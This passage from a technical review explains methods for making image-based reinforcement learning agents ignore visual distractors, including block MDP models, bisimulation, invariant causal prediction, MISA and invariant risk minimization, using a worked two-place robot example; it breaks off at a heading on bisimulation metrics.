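# Learning representations that ignore visual distractors in pixel-based reinforcement learning

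## Distractors in pixel-based reinforcement learning, and how they are modelled

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward and a new observation, and over many attempts changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In pixel-based reinforcement learning the observations are images, which contain a lot that the task does not need. A robot arm that has to touch a target needs the positions of the arm and the target, but the camera also records the wallpaper, the lighting and people walking past. A distractor is anything in the image that varies without affecting the rewards or how the task unfolds. Agents that learn from raw images can come to depend on distractors, and several families of methods aim to prevent this. Some look for variables whose relation to the reward stays the same across versions of the task that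 look different. Others measure how similar the outcomes that follow two images will be, train the agent's vision so that a classifier cannot identify the background from its output, or keep only information about what the agent's own actions can change.

### The agent and its encoder

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of such a task. It has a set of states and a set of actions; a transition function P(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'; a reward function R(s,a); and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, so the earlier history adds nothing. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning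 for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the return from time t as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when policy π chooses the actions. Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from s when the first action is a and π chooses all later actions. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state.

In a problem small enough to work out by hand, a robot stands at place L or place R and can "stay" or "switch". Each step at R gives a reward of 1, each step at L gives 0, and the discount is 0.9. The camera image shows where the robot is and the wall behind it, which is red or blue and keeps its colour for the whole episode (one run of the task from start to end). The best policy stays at R and switches at L. Starting from R, its total discounted reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Starting from L, it gets nothing on the first step and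 then the total from R, discounted once, so its total is 0.9 × 10 = 9. One needless "stay" at L lowers the 9 to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and one needless "switch" at R lowers the 10 to 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. The wall's colour does not affect any of these totals.

Tabulating a value for every state is impossible with real images, so deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead. One network, the encoder, turns an image into a short vector called the representation. In an actor-critic method, the actor network uses that vector to output the policy, and the critic network uses it to estimate Q. The critic is trained on the rewards the agent collects, and the actor is trained to favour actions with high Q estimates. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the actor and critic share one encoder and the reinforcement-learning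 loss trains all three together. Its base algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), also gives the actor a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Rewards alone provide little information for training an encoder on complex tasks, so many methods give the encoder an additional objective. The aim of that objective is easy to state for the two-place robot, whose encoder should represent the place and not the colour.

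Many experiments in this field use the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks documented in *dm_control* (2020). In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart to swing up or balance a pole. Cheetah is a two-legged runner rewarded in proportion to its forward speed, up to 10 metres per second. Walker has to keep its torso upright and, in the harder versions, walk or run. Finger has to turn or spin a body on a hinge, and reacher is a two-link arm that has to touch a target. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so undiscounted returns range from 0 to 1,000. *dm_control* treats anything below 800 as clearly short of optimal. By default the agent receives numbers such as joint positions and velocities, but a software wrapper can substitute images. In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019), this changes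 the cartpole observation from 5 numbers to an 84 by 84 pixel colour image, which is about 21,000 numbers. The suite is still a standard benchmark, although *V-Simba* (2026) leaves out the easy tasks.

### Why irrelevant pixels do harm

Distractors take up capacity in the representation and slow learning for the actor and the critic. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that learns its representation by reconstruction, in which a second network has to rebuild the image from the encoder's output. The reconstruction error counts the leaves on a roadside tree as much as the traffic lights, so training uses part of the representation's limited capacity for leaves. Echchahed and Castro point out that a representation with too much information slows learning, while one with too little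 puts the optimal policy out of reach. If the two-place robot's encoder outputs the colour along with the place, the critic has to evaluate four cases instead of two, and with ten such two-valued details it would have to evaluate 2,048. A neural network need not learn every case separately, but it has to learn from the data that cases differing only in these details have equal value.

Distractors can also mislead an agent when they happen to correlate with reward. Suppose that in the training episodes the robot stood at R mostly when the wall was red. Red then predicts reward, and a critic that attaches value to red walls fits the data nearly as well as one that attaches value to R. If the wall is repainted, the first critic's estimates will be wrong. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) warn in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* that correlations which hold in some training environments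 but vanish at test time can cause catastrophic failures. An environment here is one version of the task with its own visual appearance. Such a correlation can come from having too few episodes, from how someone set up the training environments, or from the agent's own behaviour. If an early policy goes to R only in front of red walls, red and R will be correlated in the data it gathers, even though nothing in the world connects them.

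Benchmarks with clean images hide much of the effect of distractors. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) compares three ways of training a representation on DeepMind Control tasks, one of which is reconstruction. All three perform about equally on the original images, but their performance differs clearly once simple moving distractors are added. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) tested LeWM, a recent model, on images with two coloured rectangles added at the edges. It had a success rate of 0.07 on a reaching task and 0.01 on pushing a block to a target, compared with published rates of 0.86 and 0.96 on clean images. LeWM's encoder learns by self-prediction, meaning that its current output and the action have to predict its next output. It does not reconstruct images, so avoiding reconstruction is not enough to protect an encoder from distractors.

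### Learning despite distractors, and coping with new ones

"Robustness" can mean either that an agent learns its task well despite distractors in the training images, or that it works without further training when new distractors appear. In-distribution tests measure the first by reusing the training distractors, and out-of-distribution tests measure the second by introducing new ones. Luo and colleagues specify that an out-of-distribution test keeps the task states, their dynamics and the rewards the same as in training, and changes only the starting distribution and dynamics of the distractors, for instance by taking the background videos from a separate collection.

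The two-place robot can pass the in-distribution test and still fail a test with unseen distractors. If its encoder reports both place and colour, the critic can learn that L-red and L-blue have the same value, so the agent will earn the full return on red and blue walls. But the encoder's output may be anything for a green wall, which was not in the training data, so the agent may fail there.

A policy can also score well among distractors without an encoder that filters them out. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) put videos of moving cars behind simulated robots and Atari games, and found that policies for some of the robot tasks ignored the image and ran through a fixed pattern of movement. Such a policy would keep its score against any background. The benchmark drew its training and test backgrounds from the same pool of 840 videos, so it would now be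 called an in-distribution test. According to Luo and colleagues, most later studies of distance-based encoders report only out-of-distribution scores, so a low score may mean that the agent never learned the task among the distractors or that it learned the task but could not transfer it. Reporting both in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores would distinguish these cases.

### Three models of where images come from

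To prove that an encoder can find the task state, one has to assume something about how the world produces images. The simplest such assumption is the block MDP, which Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, named and formalised. It has a finite set of hidden states, a transition function p(s'|s,a) over them, and an emission function q(x|s), the probability that hidden state s produces image x. The agent sees x and never s. The defining condition is that each image can come from only one hidden state. The possible images therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each hidden state, and there exists a perfect decoding function f* that maps every image to its source. Without that condition the process would be partially observable. With it, the images themselves obey the Markov property:

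P(x'|x,a) = q(x'|f*(x')) p(f*(x')|f*(x),a)

The next image comes from decoding the current image into its hidden state, moving to a new hidden state, and drawing an image from that state's block. Decoding is useful because the number of images may be infinite, and the algorithm of Du and colleagues needs an amount of experience that grows with the number of hidden states, not directly with the number of images. They acknowledge that the block condition looks severe, but argue that efficient learning requires it if rewards may depend arbitrarily on the hidden state.

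Because q depends only on the current hidden state, everything else in the picture is drawn anew at every step. This describes camera grain, but not the wall behind the two-place robot, which stays red or stays blue. One can still treat the problem as a block MDP by including the colour in the hidden state, which gives the four states L-red, L-blue, R-red and R-blue. But the perfect decoder then recovers the colour, which the encoder should discard.

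Zhang and colleagues extend the block MDP to several environments at once. All of them share the hidden states, actions, transitions and rewards, and each environment e has its own emission function q_e. An image that can occur in two environments must have the same hidden state in both: a change of wallpaper is harmless, but a second room in which the picture of L looks just like the first room's picture of R would break the model. To admit distractors that persist, they then define a relaxed block MDP. It adds a noise variable n, which moves separately from the task state s, and the pair follows

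p(s'|s,a) p_e(n'|s,n)

The noise may depend on the task state, and in a different way in each environment, as long as it does not affect the expected reward. For example, one house might have a lamp that turns on when the robot first visits R and then stays on. In that house the light is correlated with high reward, so an agent trained there may wait for the light in other houses, which have no such lamp.

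Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, cut the link from the task to the noise. In their exogenous block MDP the hidden state is a pair (s,n), s and n start independently of each other, and the transition splits into two factors:

p(s',n'|s,n,a) = p(s'|s,a) p(n'|n)

Efroni and colleagues give the example of an agent walking past a pond in a park. The agent's position on the path is s, and the noise n includes the ducks, the ripples, the swaying trees and the light. The noise can take any number of values and change in any way, as long as it changes independently of the agent's position and actions. An ordinary block MDP of the park would need a separate hidden state for every combination of a position and an arrangement of ducks. The data needed by their learning algorithm grows polynomially with the number of positions,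 regardless of how many values the noise can take, although they prove this only for tasks in which actions have nearly deterministic effects.

Luo and colleagues make explicit that the reward depends on s and not on n, and they express common test backgrounds in this form. For a looping video, n is the frame number, which goes up by one at each step and starts again after the last frame. For a still picture, n' = n. The wall colour also stays the same from step to step, so the two-place robot's environment is an exogenous block MDP, provided the starting colour does not depend on the starting place. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses the same persistent type of noise in a theoretical construction with two time steps.

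The factorised transition also limits how accidental correlations can form. If s and n start out independent and the agent's actions do not depend on the distractors (a noise-free policy), s and n remain independent at every later step. Place and colour can still correlate by chance in a small sample, but this correlation disappears with more data, unlike the correlation that a policy can create by reacting to the colour. The equations would still hold if the colour were included in s and n were left empty, so *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) specifies that s should be minimal.

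The table shows how each model treats some distractors that the two-place robot might encounter. The block MDP in the table has only the robot's place as its hidden state.

| What appears in the image | Block MDP | Relaxed block MDP | Exogenous block MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera grain, new at every step | fits | fits | fits |
| Wall colour that lasts for the episode | does not fit | fits | fits |
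| Looping video on the wall | does not fit | fits | fits |
| Lamp that stays on after the first visit to R | does not fit | fits | does not fit |
| Screen that shows a new picture whenever the robot switches | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit |
| Curtain that sometimes hides the robot | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit |

Researchers have built tests like the screen. *CIG* (2026) overwrites a region of the image with unpredictable content each time the agent takes a certain action that is useless for the task, so the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears. The exogenous model still holds if the picture counts as part of s, but a method that recovers s will then keep the picture. The curtain violates the block condition. Byrd and colleagues, who use the exogenous block MDP in their own method, acknowledge that it cannot handle anything that covers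 up the task.

These models also place visual distractors in the part of the world that no action can change, but something the agent cannot change may still matter to its task. A driver cannot change a traffic light, for example, but needs to respond to it. In the inventory problems of *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026), customer demand does not depend on what the shop orders, but it helps determine the reward. If the reward may depend only on s, then s must include traffic lights and demand, even though their transitions do not depend on the action. An encoder that keeps only what the agent controls would discard them.

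### State abstraction and the bisimulation relation

An encoder that drops the wall colour treats L-red and L-blue as one state. This is an example of state abstraction, a function φ that maps states to a smaller set of abstract states. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman list five properties that an abstraction might preserve. From most to least demanding, they are the one-step model (the immediate rewards and the transitions), the value of every action under every policy, the value of every action under the optimal policy, the best action together with its value, and the best action alone. Preserving less allows more states to be merged. If an abstraction preserves any of the first four, an optimal policy for the merged states is also optimal in the original problem. This is not guaranteed if it preserves only the best action. In a grid world that Walsh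 and colleagues work through, a single coordinate of the position is enough to determine the best action, but standard planning on that coordinate produces a suboptimal policy.

A bisimulation relation is the exact form of the most demanding property. It groups states so that, whenever s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group, two conditions hold for every action a:

R(s₁,a) = R(s₂,a)

P(G|s₁,a) = P(G|s₂,a) for every group G

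Here P(G|s,a) is the total probability of landing in group G. Because the second condition compares groups rather than individual states, the grouping can ignore distractors. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot, whose observations can be grouped by where the dishes are and how dirty they are. Changing the wallpaper doesn't move an observation to a different group.

Only two relations on the four states of the two-place robot meet the definition. One has the groups {L-red, L-blue} and {R-red, R-blue}. The other is the identity relation, in which every state is its own group. No group may contain both an L state and an R state, because their rewards differ. L-red and L-blue cannot be merged while R-red and R-blue are kept apart, because "switch" leads from L-red to R-red and from L-blue to R-blue, which would then be in different groups. Freed and colleagues note that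 the identity relation always meets the definition and removes nothing, so an encoder that satisfies both conditions may still carry every distractor. The useful relation is the coarsest one, whose groups can replace the original states without any loss of optimal performance.

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) summarises a procedure by Givan, Dean and Greig that finds the coarsest relation for a small MDP with known probabilities. The procedure starts with all states in one group and splits any group whose members differ in reward or in their chances of reaching some group, until no group needs splitting. The two-place robot needs only one split, which separates the L states from the R states because their rewards differ. After that, "stay" keeps every member of a group where it is and "switch" sends every member to the other group, so the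 procedure stops, and the final groups do not distinguish states by colour.

In any exogenous block MDP, grouping images by s gives a bisimulation relation, though not always the coarsest, because some of what the agent controls may never influence a reward. If the reward at R is removed, the coarsest bisimulation puts all four states of the example in one group, although the robot still controls where it stands. Efroni and colleagues criticize bisimulation for this in tasks with rare rewards, because until the agent has found its first reward, the relation provides no basis for distinguishing one place from another and so doesn't help the agent explore.

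## Selecting causal variables by invariance across environments

When the two-place robot's training data show it at R mostly in front of red walls, place and colour both predict the reward. A second environment can separate them, because place will predict the reward there exactly as before, but colour may not. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. They applied it to gene-knockout data, among other things. Zhang and colleagues later adapted it to reinforcement learning.

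### Invariant causal prediction

The procedure takes a target variable Y and a list of candidate predictors, all recorded in several environments. It relies on a property of direct causes: if nothing interferes with Y itself, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same in every environment, whatever happens to the other variables. Peters and colleagues work mainly with a linear version and mostly assume that no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. If S* is the set of direct causes, then in every environment e

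Y^e = μ + γ·X^e_{S*} + ε^e

with the same constant μ, the same coefficients γ and the same distribution of the noise ε, which is independent of the causes. For every subset S of the candidates, the procedure tests whether one equation of this kind fits all the environments. One of the proposed tests fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the leftover errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. The output is the intersection of all the sets that pass, that is, the variables that every accepted set contains.

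In the example of the two-place robot, the target is the reward and the candidate variables are place and colour. Red and blue walls are equally common in both environments. The robot is at R in 90% of red cases and 30% of blue cases in environment A, and in 60% of red cases and 20% of blue cases in environment B.

| Variables used | Average reward in A | Average reward in B | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
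| none | 0.6 | 0.4 | no |
| colour | 0.9 on red, 0.3 on blue | 0.6 on red, 0.2 on blue | no |
| place | 1 at R, 0 at L | 1 at R, 0 at L | yes |
| place and colour | 1 at R, 0 at L, on either colour | 1 at R, 0 at L, on either colour | yes |

Both accepted sets contain the place, but only one contains the colour, so the procedure returns their intersection, which is the place. Taking the intersection matters because a sufficient set still passes the test when a useless variable is added to it.

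If A and B were identical, all four sets would pass. One of them is the empty set, so the intersection that the procedure returns would be empty. The same happens with data from a single environment. The result can also be empty when the environments differ. Suppose B had the same 90% and 30% as A but more red walls. Then colour alone and place alone would each pass, and these two sets have no variable in common. An empty result therefore means that the data were not enough to identify which variables affect the reward, not that none do.

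If each test wrongly rejects a valid set with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α the procedure outputs only direct causes. This is because the test accepts S*, the set of direct causes, with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the intersection of the accepted sets contains only variables in S*. The experimenter does not need to know what changed between the environments.

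Even with this guarantee, the procedure can miss causes. For an encoder, a missing cause can be worse than an extra variable, which the policy may still learn to ignore. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the procedure can find every direct cause if, for each variable other than the target, some environment intervenes on that variable alone. A single additional environment is also enough if it changes the noise on all these variables simultaneously, by independent random amounts.

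### From the causes of the reward to its ancestors

Zhang and colleagues apply this to an agent that observes a list of variables. They assume that, given all the variables at one time step, the variables at the next step are independent of each other. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, a thesis that revises the work, points out that this excludes two variables set by a shared coin flip at each step. Zhang and colleagues also assume that each environment comes from an intervention that either fixes one variable's value or changes its distribution.

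By their Theorem 1, if an abstraction keeps exactly the causal ancestors of the reward, then grouping observations that agree on these variables gives a bisimulation relation in every environment. The causal ancestors are the variables that affect the reward now or, through other variables, later.

The direct causes of the reward would not be enough to predict the return. In the CartPole benchmark, the reward depends only on the position of the cart and the angle of the pole, but the agent also needs both velocities to predict the return. Two states with the same position and angle but different velocities give the same reward now, but lead to different positions and angles a moment later. Grouping them satisfies the first condition of a bisimulation relation, equal rewards, but violates the second, equal chances of reaching each group. The set of ancestors avoids this problem because it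 contains the causes of all its members. Their next values depend only on their current values and the action, so the remaining variables do not affect them.

To find the ancestors, Zhang and colleagues run invariant causal prediction repeatedly, on stored transitions labelled with their environment:

1. Start with an empty set S and a to-do list that contains only the reward.
2. Take a target off the list and search for its direct causes among the variables at the previous step. With n variables, run each search at level α/n, so that the chance of any error stays below about α.
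3. Add the causes to S, and put those that have not yet been targets on the list.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

In CartPole, a successful run would first return position and angle as causes of the reward, and then the velocities as causes of the next position and angle. The published pseudocode has a small error. Implemented literally, it would stop at the direct causes of the reward, because it adds variables to S before using them as targets and skips any target already in S.

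The number of subsets to test grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 20 variables already give about a million for each target. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets or first screening the variables with an ordinary sparse regression, but neither would make the search practical for the thousands of numbers in a camera image. Pixels are also poor candidates for causal variables, because the same pixel may show the arm at one moment and the wall at the next. Finally, the algorithm assumes that the reward and the next state are linear functions of the current variables.

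Zhang and colleagues tested it on a problem with three variables:

x₁' = x₁ + ε₁

x₂' = x₂ + ε₂

x₃' = x₂ + ε₃

Lyle specifies a reward that is a linear function of x₁ and x₂. The third variable, x₃, is a noisy, delayed copy of x₂ and affects nothing. The algorithm used three training environments with different noise distributions and selected x₁ and x₂. The experimenters then trained one linear predictor on these two variables and another on all three, and tested both in new environments with x₃ set to fixed values. The predictor without x₃ had no generalization error, while the other's error grew with the value of x₃, as it must for any predictor that gives x₃ some weight. The result confirms the theory in a case built to satisfy its assumptions.

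### Which environments the theorem needs

The theorem requires the environments to differ only in variables that are not ancestors of the reward. Locking a joint of the robot in one environment, for example, would change how the task unfolds there, and the environments would no longer share their hidden dynamics. Finding the causes, however, may require environments that differ in those ancestors. Suppose only the wallpaper differs between two houses and the robot behaves the same way in both. It will collect the same rewards in both, so the empty set will pass the test and the procedure will return nothing. In the worked example, the procedure succeeds because the robot is at R more often in A than in B.

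Lyle resolves the conflict by allowing interventions on the reward's ancestors in training environments, where they help to identify those ancestors, but not in test environments. Once the variables are known, the agent learns its values in environments without such interventions. Lyle also mentions a variant that returns the largest set of variables with an invariant predictor, for use when the training environments fix each non-ancestor in turn. In the two-place robot example, place and colour together also have an invariant predictor, so this variant would have to discard variables with a coefficient of zero.

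Zhang and colleagues use a counterexample to show that an abstraction can fail in a new environment if the training environments do not vary enough. If an irrelevant variable has the same value in every training environment, an abstraction that includes the variable works perfectly in training but becomes invalid when a test environment adds noise to that variable. For example, if every training room has a grey floor, the training data contain no evidence about whether the floor's colour matters.

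### A version for images

For images, Zhang and colleagues replace the search over subsets with a neural network trained by gradient descent. They call both algorithms MISA, for model-irrelevance state abstraction. The image version splits what it extracts from an image x into two vectors. A shared encoder φ should output the task state, and a second encoder ψ, separate for each environment, should output everything else. Each vector has its own dynamics model, f_s for the task state and f_η for the rest, which predicts the next vector from the current one and the action. A decoder D combines the two predictions into a prediction of the next image x'. The dynamics loss is the squared error of that image, averaged over the data from each environment and summed over environments:

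J_D = Σ_e E[ (D(f_s(a, φ(x)), f_η(a, ψ(x))) − x')² ]

The reward loss is the squared error of a reward model that sees only the shared representation:

J_R = Σ_e E[ (R(φ(x), a, φ(x')) − r)² ]

A classifier C tries to identify the environment from φ(x). The encoder φ trains against it, and its objective includes the entropy H of the classifier's output, which is highest when the classifier gives every environment the same probability. The full objective, to be minimised, is

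J = J_D + α_R J_R − α_C H(C(φ(x)))

where α_R and α_C are weights. Training alternates between the parts. The agent collects transitions in every environment, the environment-specific networks take a step on J_D, the shared networks take a step on J, and the classifier takes a step towards guessing the environment correctly. Adversarial methods often set up the same contest by gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

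Although the method reconstructs images, φ does not have to encode the background, because ψ can supply it to the decoder. This split is not guaranteed, however, because J_D would be just as low if ψ encoded the robot too. In that case, only the reward loss would train φ to represent anything. That loss covers a single step, so it favours direct causes of the reward over indirect ones.

Theorem 1 is about choosing from a list of variables, so it does not cover the image version, which has no list and runs no test of invariance. The image version also aims at a different condition. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, distinguish methods that make the distribution of the features the same in every environment from methods that make the distribution of the target, given the features, the same. Invariant causal prediction does the second, while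 the image version's classifier pushes towards the first. In the worked example, the robot is at R in 60% of the cases in A and 40% in B, so a classifier that sees only the place can identify the environment correctly 60% of the time. The entropy term therefore penalises the encoder for keeping the place, which is the only variable that invariant causal prediction returns.

Zhang and colleagues do prove bounds that apply to learned representations. One concerns a dynamics model trained in one environment and used in another. Its average error in the new environment is at most

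δ + 2LW

where δ is its largest expected error in the training environment, L limits how sharply the dynamics can change between nearby representations, and W is the distance between the distributions of representations in the two environments. If the encoder ignores the wallpaper, and the agent visits the same places in both environments, W is zero. But the bound doesn't show that training produces such an encoder, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its conditions are hard to guarantee in practice. Lyle likewise writes that guarantees for new environments are harder to obtain here than for variable selection.

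### Tests on colours, cameras and copied variables

Zhang and colleagues ran three experiments with the neural version, each with 10 random seeds. The first used images of the cheetah task with plain backgrounds. They drew two background colours at random for training and two more for testing, and measured how well the learned model predicted in the test environments. One baseline was MISA with a single training environment. Another was a single model trained on the pooled data from both environments, with nothing to encourage invariance. The third was invariant risk minimization (IRM), which requires a single predictor on top of the representation to be optimal in every environment. MISA with two environments had the lowest error. Pooling the data helped, but less. IRM's error started much higher and fell slowly, and Zhang and colleagues describe IRM as "very brittle to tune in practice".

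In the second experiment, the environments differed in camera angle. An expert policy, trained on the cheetah's joint positions and velocities, supplied the actions. Networks learned to predict these actions from images taken at two angles and were tested on a third. The test error rose during training for every method, but more slowly for MISA than for the baselines trained on one environment or on both together. A new camera angle is a harder change than a new background because it also changes how the robot looks.

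Only the third experiment involved reinforcement learning, and it did not use images. The agent observed a short list of numbers and had to swing up the pole in cartpole, using SAC with an added linear encoder. The list included two distractors, an environment identifier and a copy of one of the state variables. The copy was multiplied by 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 3 in the test environment. The experimenters also added noise to the original variable, which made the copy the cleaner signal and gave the agent a reason to use it. MISA had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than SAC trained on the pooled data or SAC with IRM applied to the critic. Plain SAC failed to generalize even without the added noise.

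The evidence for image-based control is therefore indirect. The experiments on images measured prediction errors, and the experiment that measured an agent's performance gave it at most about 10 numbers as input, two of them irrelevant. Lyle explains that this experiment returned to state variables because a policy that is still learning may visit different states in different environments, which makes invariance harder to learn. A classifier can then recognise the environment from the task state alone.

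### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) extends the principle behind invariant causal prediction to learned features. With L_e for the prediction loss in environment e, φ for the features and w for a predictor on top of them, the objective is to minimise

Σ_e L_e(w∘φ), subject to w being optimal for φ in every environment e

In the worked example, colour fails this condition because the best prediction for a red wall is 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B, so no single w is optimal in both. Place meets the condition because the best prediction is 1 at R and 0 at L in both environments.

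Solving this exactly is difficult because the constraint contains an optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version lets φ output the prediction itself and replaces w by a single number fixed at 1. It then penalises each environment in which changing that number would lower the loss:

Σ_e [ L_e(φ) + λ |∂L_e(w·φ)/∂w|² ], with the derivative taken at w = 1

With λ = 0 this is ordinary training on pooled data, and a larger λ enforces the constraint more strictly.

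*Invariant Risk Minimization* proves a guarantee for linear problems, but the guarantee requires a number of environments proportional to the number of parameters in the representation. The paper calls this theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in its experiments. It leaves the non-linear case to future work.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a simpler threshold in a model where the label y is +1 or −1. Some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The other d_e features, called environmental features, have mean y·μ_e, where μ_e depends on the environment. If the image is a linear function of all these features, the exact IRM objective yields the right predictor when there are more than d_e environments. With d_e or fewer, its optimum uses environmental features, even with unlimited data from each environment.

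With too few environments, environmental features can satisfy IRM's invariance constraint. Projecting these features onto a unit vector p gives one number, which has mean y(p·μ_e) and variance σ_e² in environment e. The best linear coefficient for predicting y from this number is 2(p·μ_e)/σ_e². The constraint is met if this coefficient is the same in every environment, which gives one linear equation per environment for the d_e components of p. If there are no more environments than components, a solution generally exists. IRM will then select a predictor that uses the combined feature over one that doesn't, because the additional information lowers the training loss. In this model, excluding a background described by three numbers, such as its amounts of red, green and blue, would require four environments, and excluding a video would require many more.

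For non-linear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant but is not. Most of the data from each training environment lies in a ball around that environment's mean. The predictor's features contain only the invariant information inside these balls and all the information outside them. The IRM penalty on this predictor shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features, so it is close to zero in high dimensions. In a test environment far enough from the balls, the predictor behaves like one trained without IRM, and it is wrong on almost every input if the training correlations are reversed there. The construction shows that the IRM objective permits such a solution, but not that gradient descent would find it.

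Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) examine the practical version of IRM in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, using a problem with only two binary inputs, digit and colour. The problem simplifies Colored-MNIST, the standard demonstration of IRM, in which a network classifies handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label. The digit input disagrees with the label with the same probability in every environment, while the colour input's probability of disagreeing varies between environments.

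IRM works well when the digit gives the wrong label 25% of the time and the colour gives the wrong label 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments. If the colour is wrong 90% of the time in testing, ordinary training has a squared-error loss of 0.985, while IRM ignores the colour and has a loss of 0.375. But a small change in these error rates reverses the result. In the table, the digit is wrong 10% of the time, and the colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in testing.

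| Predictor | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical version with its constraint fully enforced | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicts zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version of IRM relies on the colour more than ordinary training does. It requires only a zero derivative in every environment, which is much weaker than the exact constraint. Among predictors that respond symmetrically to the two labels, four meet this requirement: one that always predicts zero, one that uses only the digit, and two that also use the colour. Minimising the training loss then selects one of the two that use the colour. Additional environments do not help if the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each of them. Kamath and colleagues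 also trained neural networks on the corresponding images, where IRM no longer beat ordinary training but was not clearly worse.

Kamath and colleagues also found that small sampling errors can leave no useful predictor that is exactly invariant. With three environments in which IRM would otherwise succeed, changing the error rates by half a percentage point or less caused IRM to predict zero for every input when its constraint was fully enforced. A finite λ can avoid this, but there is no principled way to choose it, and they note that the original experiments chose IRM's settings by test-set performance. These findings are consistent with the brittleness that Zhang and colleagues reported.

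The two critiques differ on how many environments are needed. In the two-input problem, any two different environments are enough for the exact objective, while in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues there must be more environments than environmental features. How much the environments overlap also matters. Kamath and colleagues note that the non-linear counterexample uses environments that barely overlap, and they cite Ahuja, Wang and others, who argue that IRM can improve on ordinary training only when the overlap is substantial. This is discouraging for visual distractors, because images with plain red walls and images with plain blue walls do not overlap at all. An encoder can treat each colour as a separate case, which leaves its behaviour on a green wall undetermined. MISA does not use the IRM penalty, but its objective doesn't constrain the encoder on unseen colours either.

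In a thesis written after both critiques, Lyle accepts that IRM needs extensive tuning and often misses the invariances it was meant to capture. Lyle also lists later work that builds on the idea, including a method by Raileanu and Fergus that used invariance across environments to improve generalization on ProcGen, a suite of procedurally generated games.

### Policies as environments

In *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) apply invariant prediction without several versions of the task. An agent's policy changes as it learns, and each policy produces a different distribution of actions and states, so they treat each policy as an environment. A and B in the worked example could be the same house under two policies, one of which takes the agent to R more often.

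They also change what the abstraction preserves. Unlike a bisimulation relation, a model-invariant abstraction is specific to one variable i, and groups two states exactly when, for every action, they give the same distribution for the next value of that variable:

φ_i(x₁) = φ_i(x₂) if and only if P(xⁱ|x₁,a) = P(xⁱ|x₂,a) for every value xⁱ and action a

This is useful when each variable depends on only a few others. As in Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues, the variables' next values must be independent given the current state and action. Tomar and colleagues prove that keeping only the direct causes of variable i gives a model-invariant abstraction for it. They also bound the loss from planning with an approximate abstraction when the training data sufficiently cover every state a policy might reach. The bound grows with the sum of the errors for each variable.

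An invariant model, which knows what each variable depends on, can recombine its experience to predict combinations of values that were never in the data. A model that counts whole states cannot. In the simplest example from Tomar and colleagues, three variables take whole-number values from −10 to 10, and each depends only on its own previous value. There are 21³ = 9,261 states, but the invariant model has to learn only 21 cases per variable for each action. Over 10 seeds, its estimates converged faster and more steadily. Tomar and colleagues also developed an approximate version for neural networks, which predicted better than standard training on tasks such as a simulated humanoid and let agents learn from less experience.

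Their method works on state variables, so it applies to images only when another method has already extracted suitable variables. It also does not remove distractors by itself, because the definition does not refer to the reward. If wall colour is one of the variables, the method will model it, although it will not use it in predictions about the robot. When policies serve as the environments, a new policy can break a correlation between place and colour that an earlier policy created, but it cannot change the wall's colour, so the effect of a colour that never varied in training remains untested.

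## Bisimulation metrics: definition and guarantees

Bisimulation depends only on rewards and transitions, so unlike invariant prediction, it does not require several environments. A bisimulation metric turns the coarsest bisimulation relation into a distance between states. This distance is zero for states that the relation groups together, and an encoder can be trained to match it.

### Why exact grouping is too brittle

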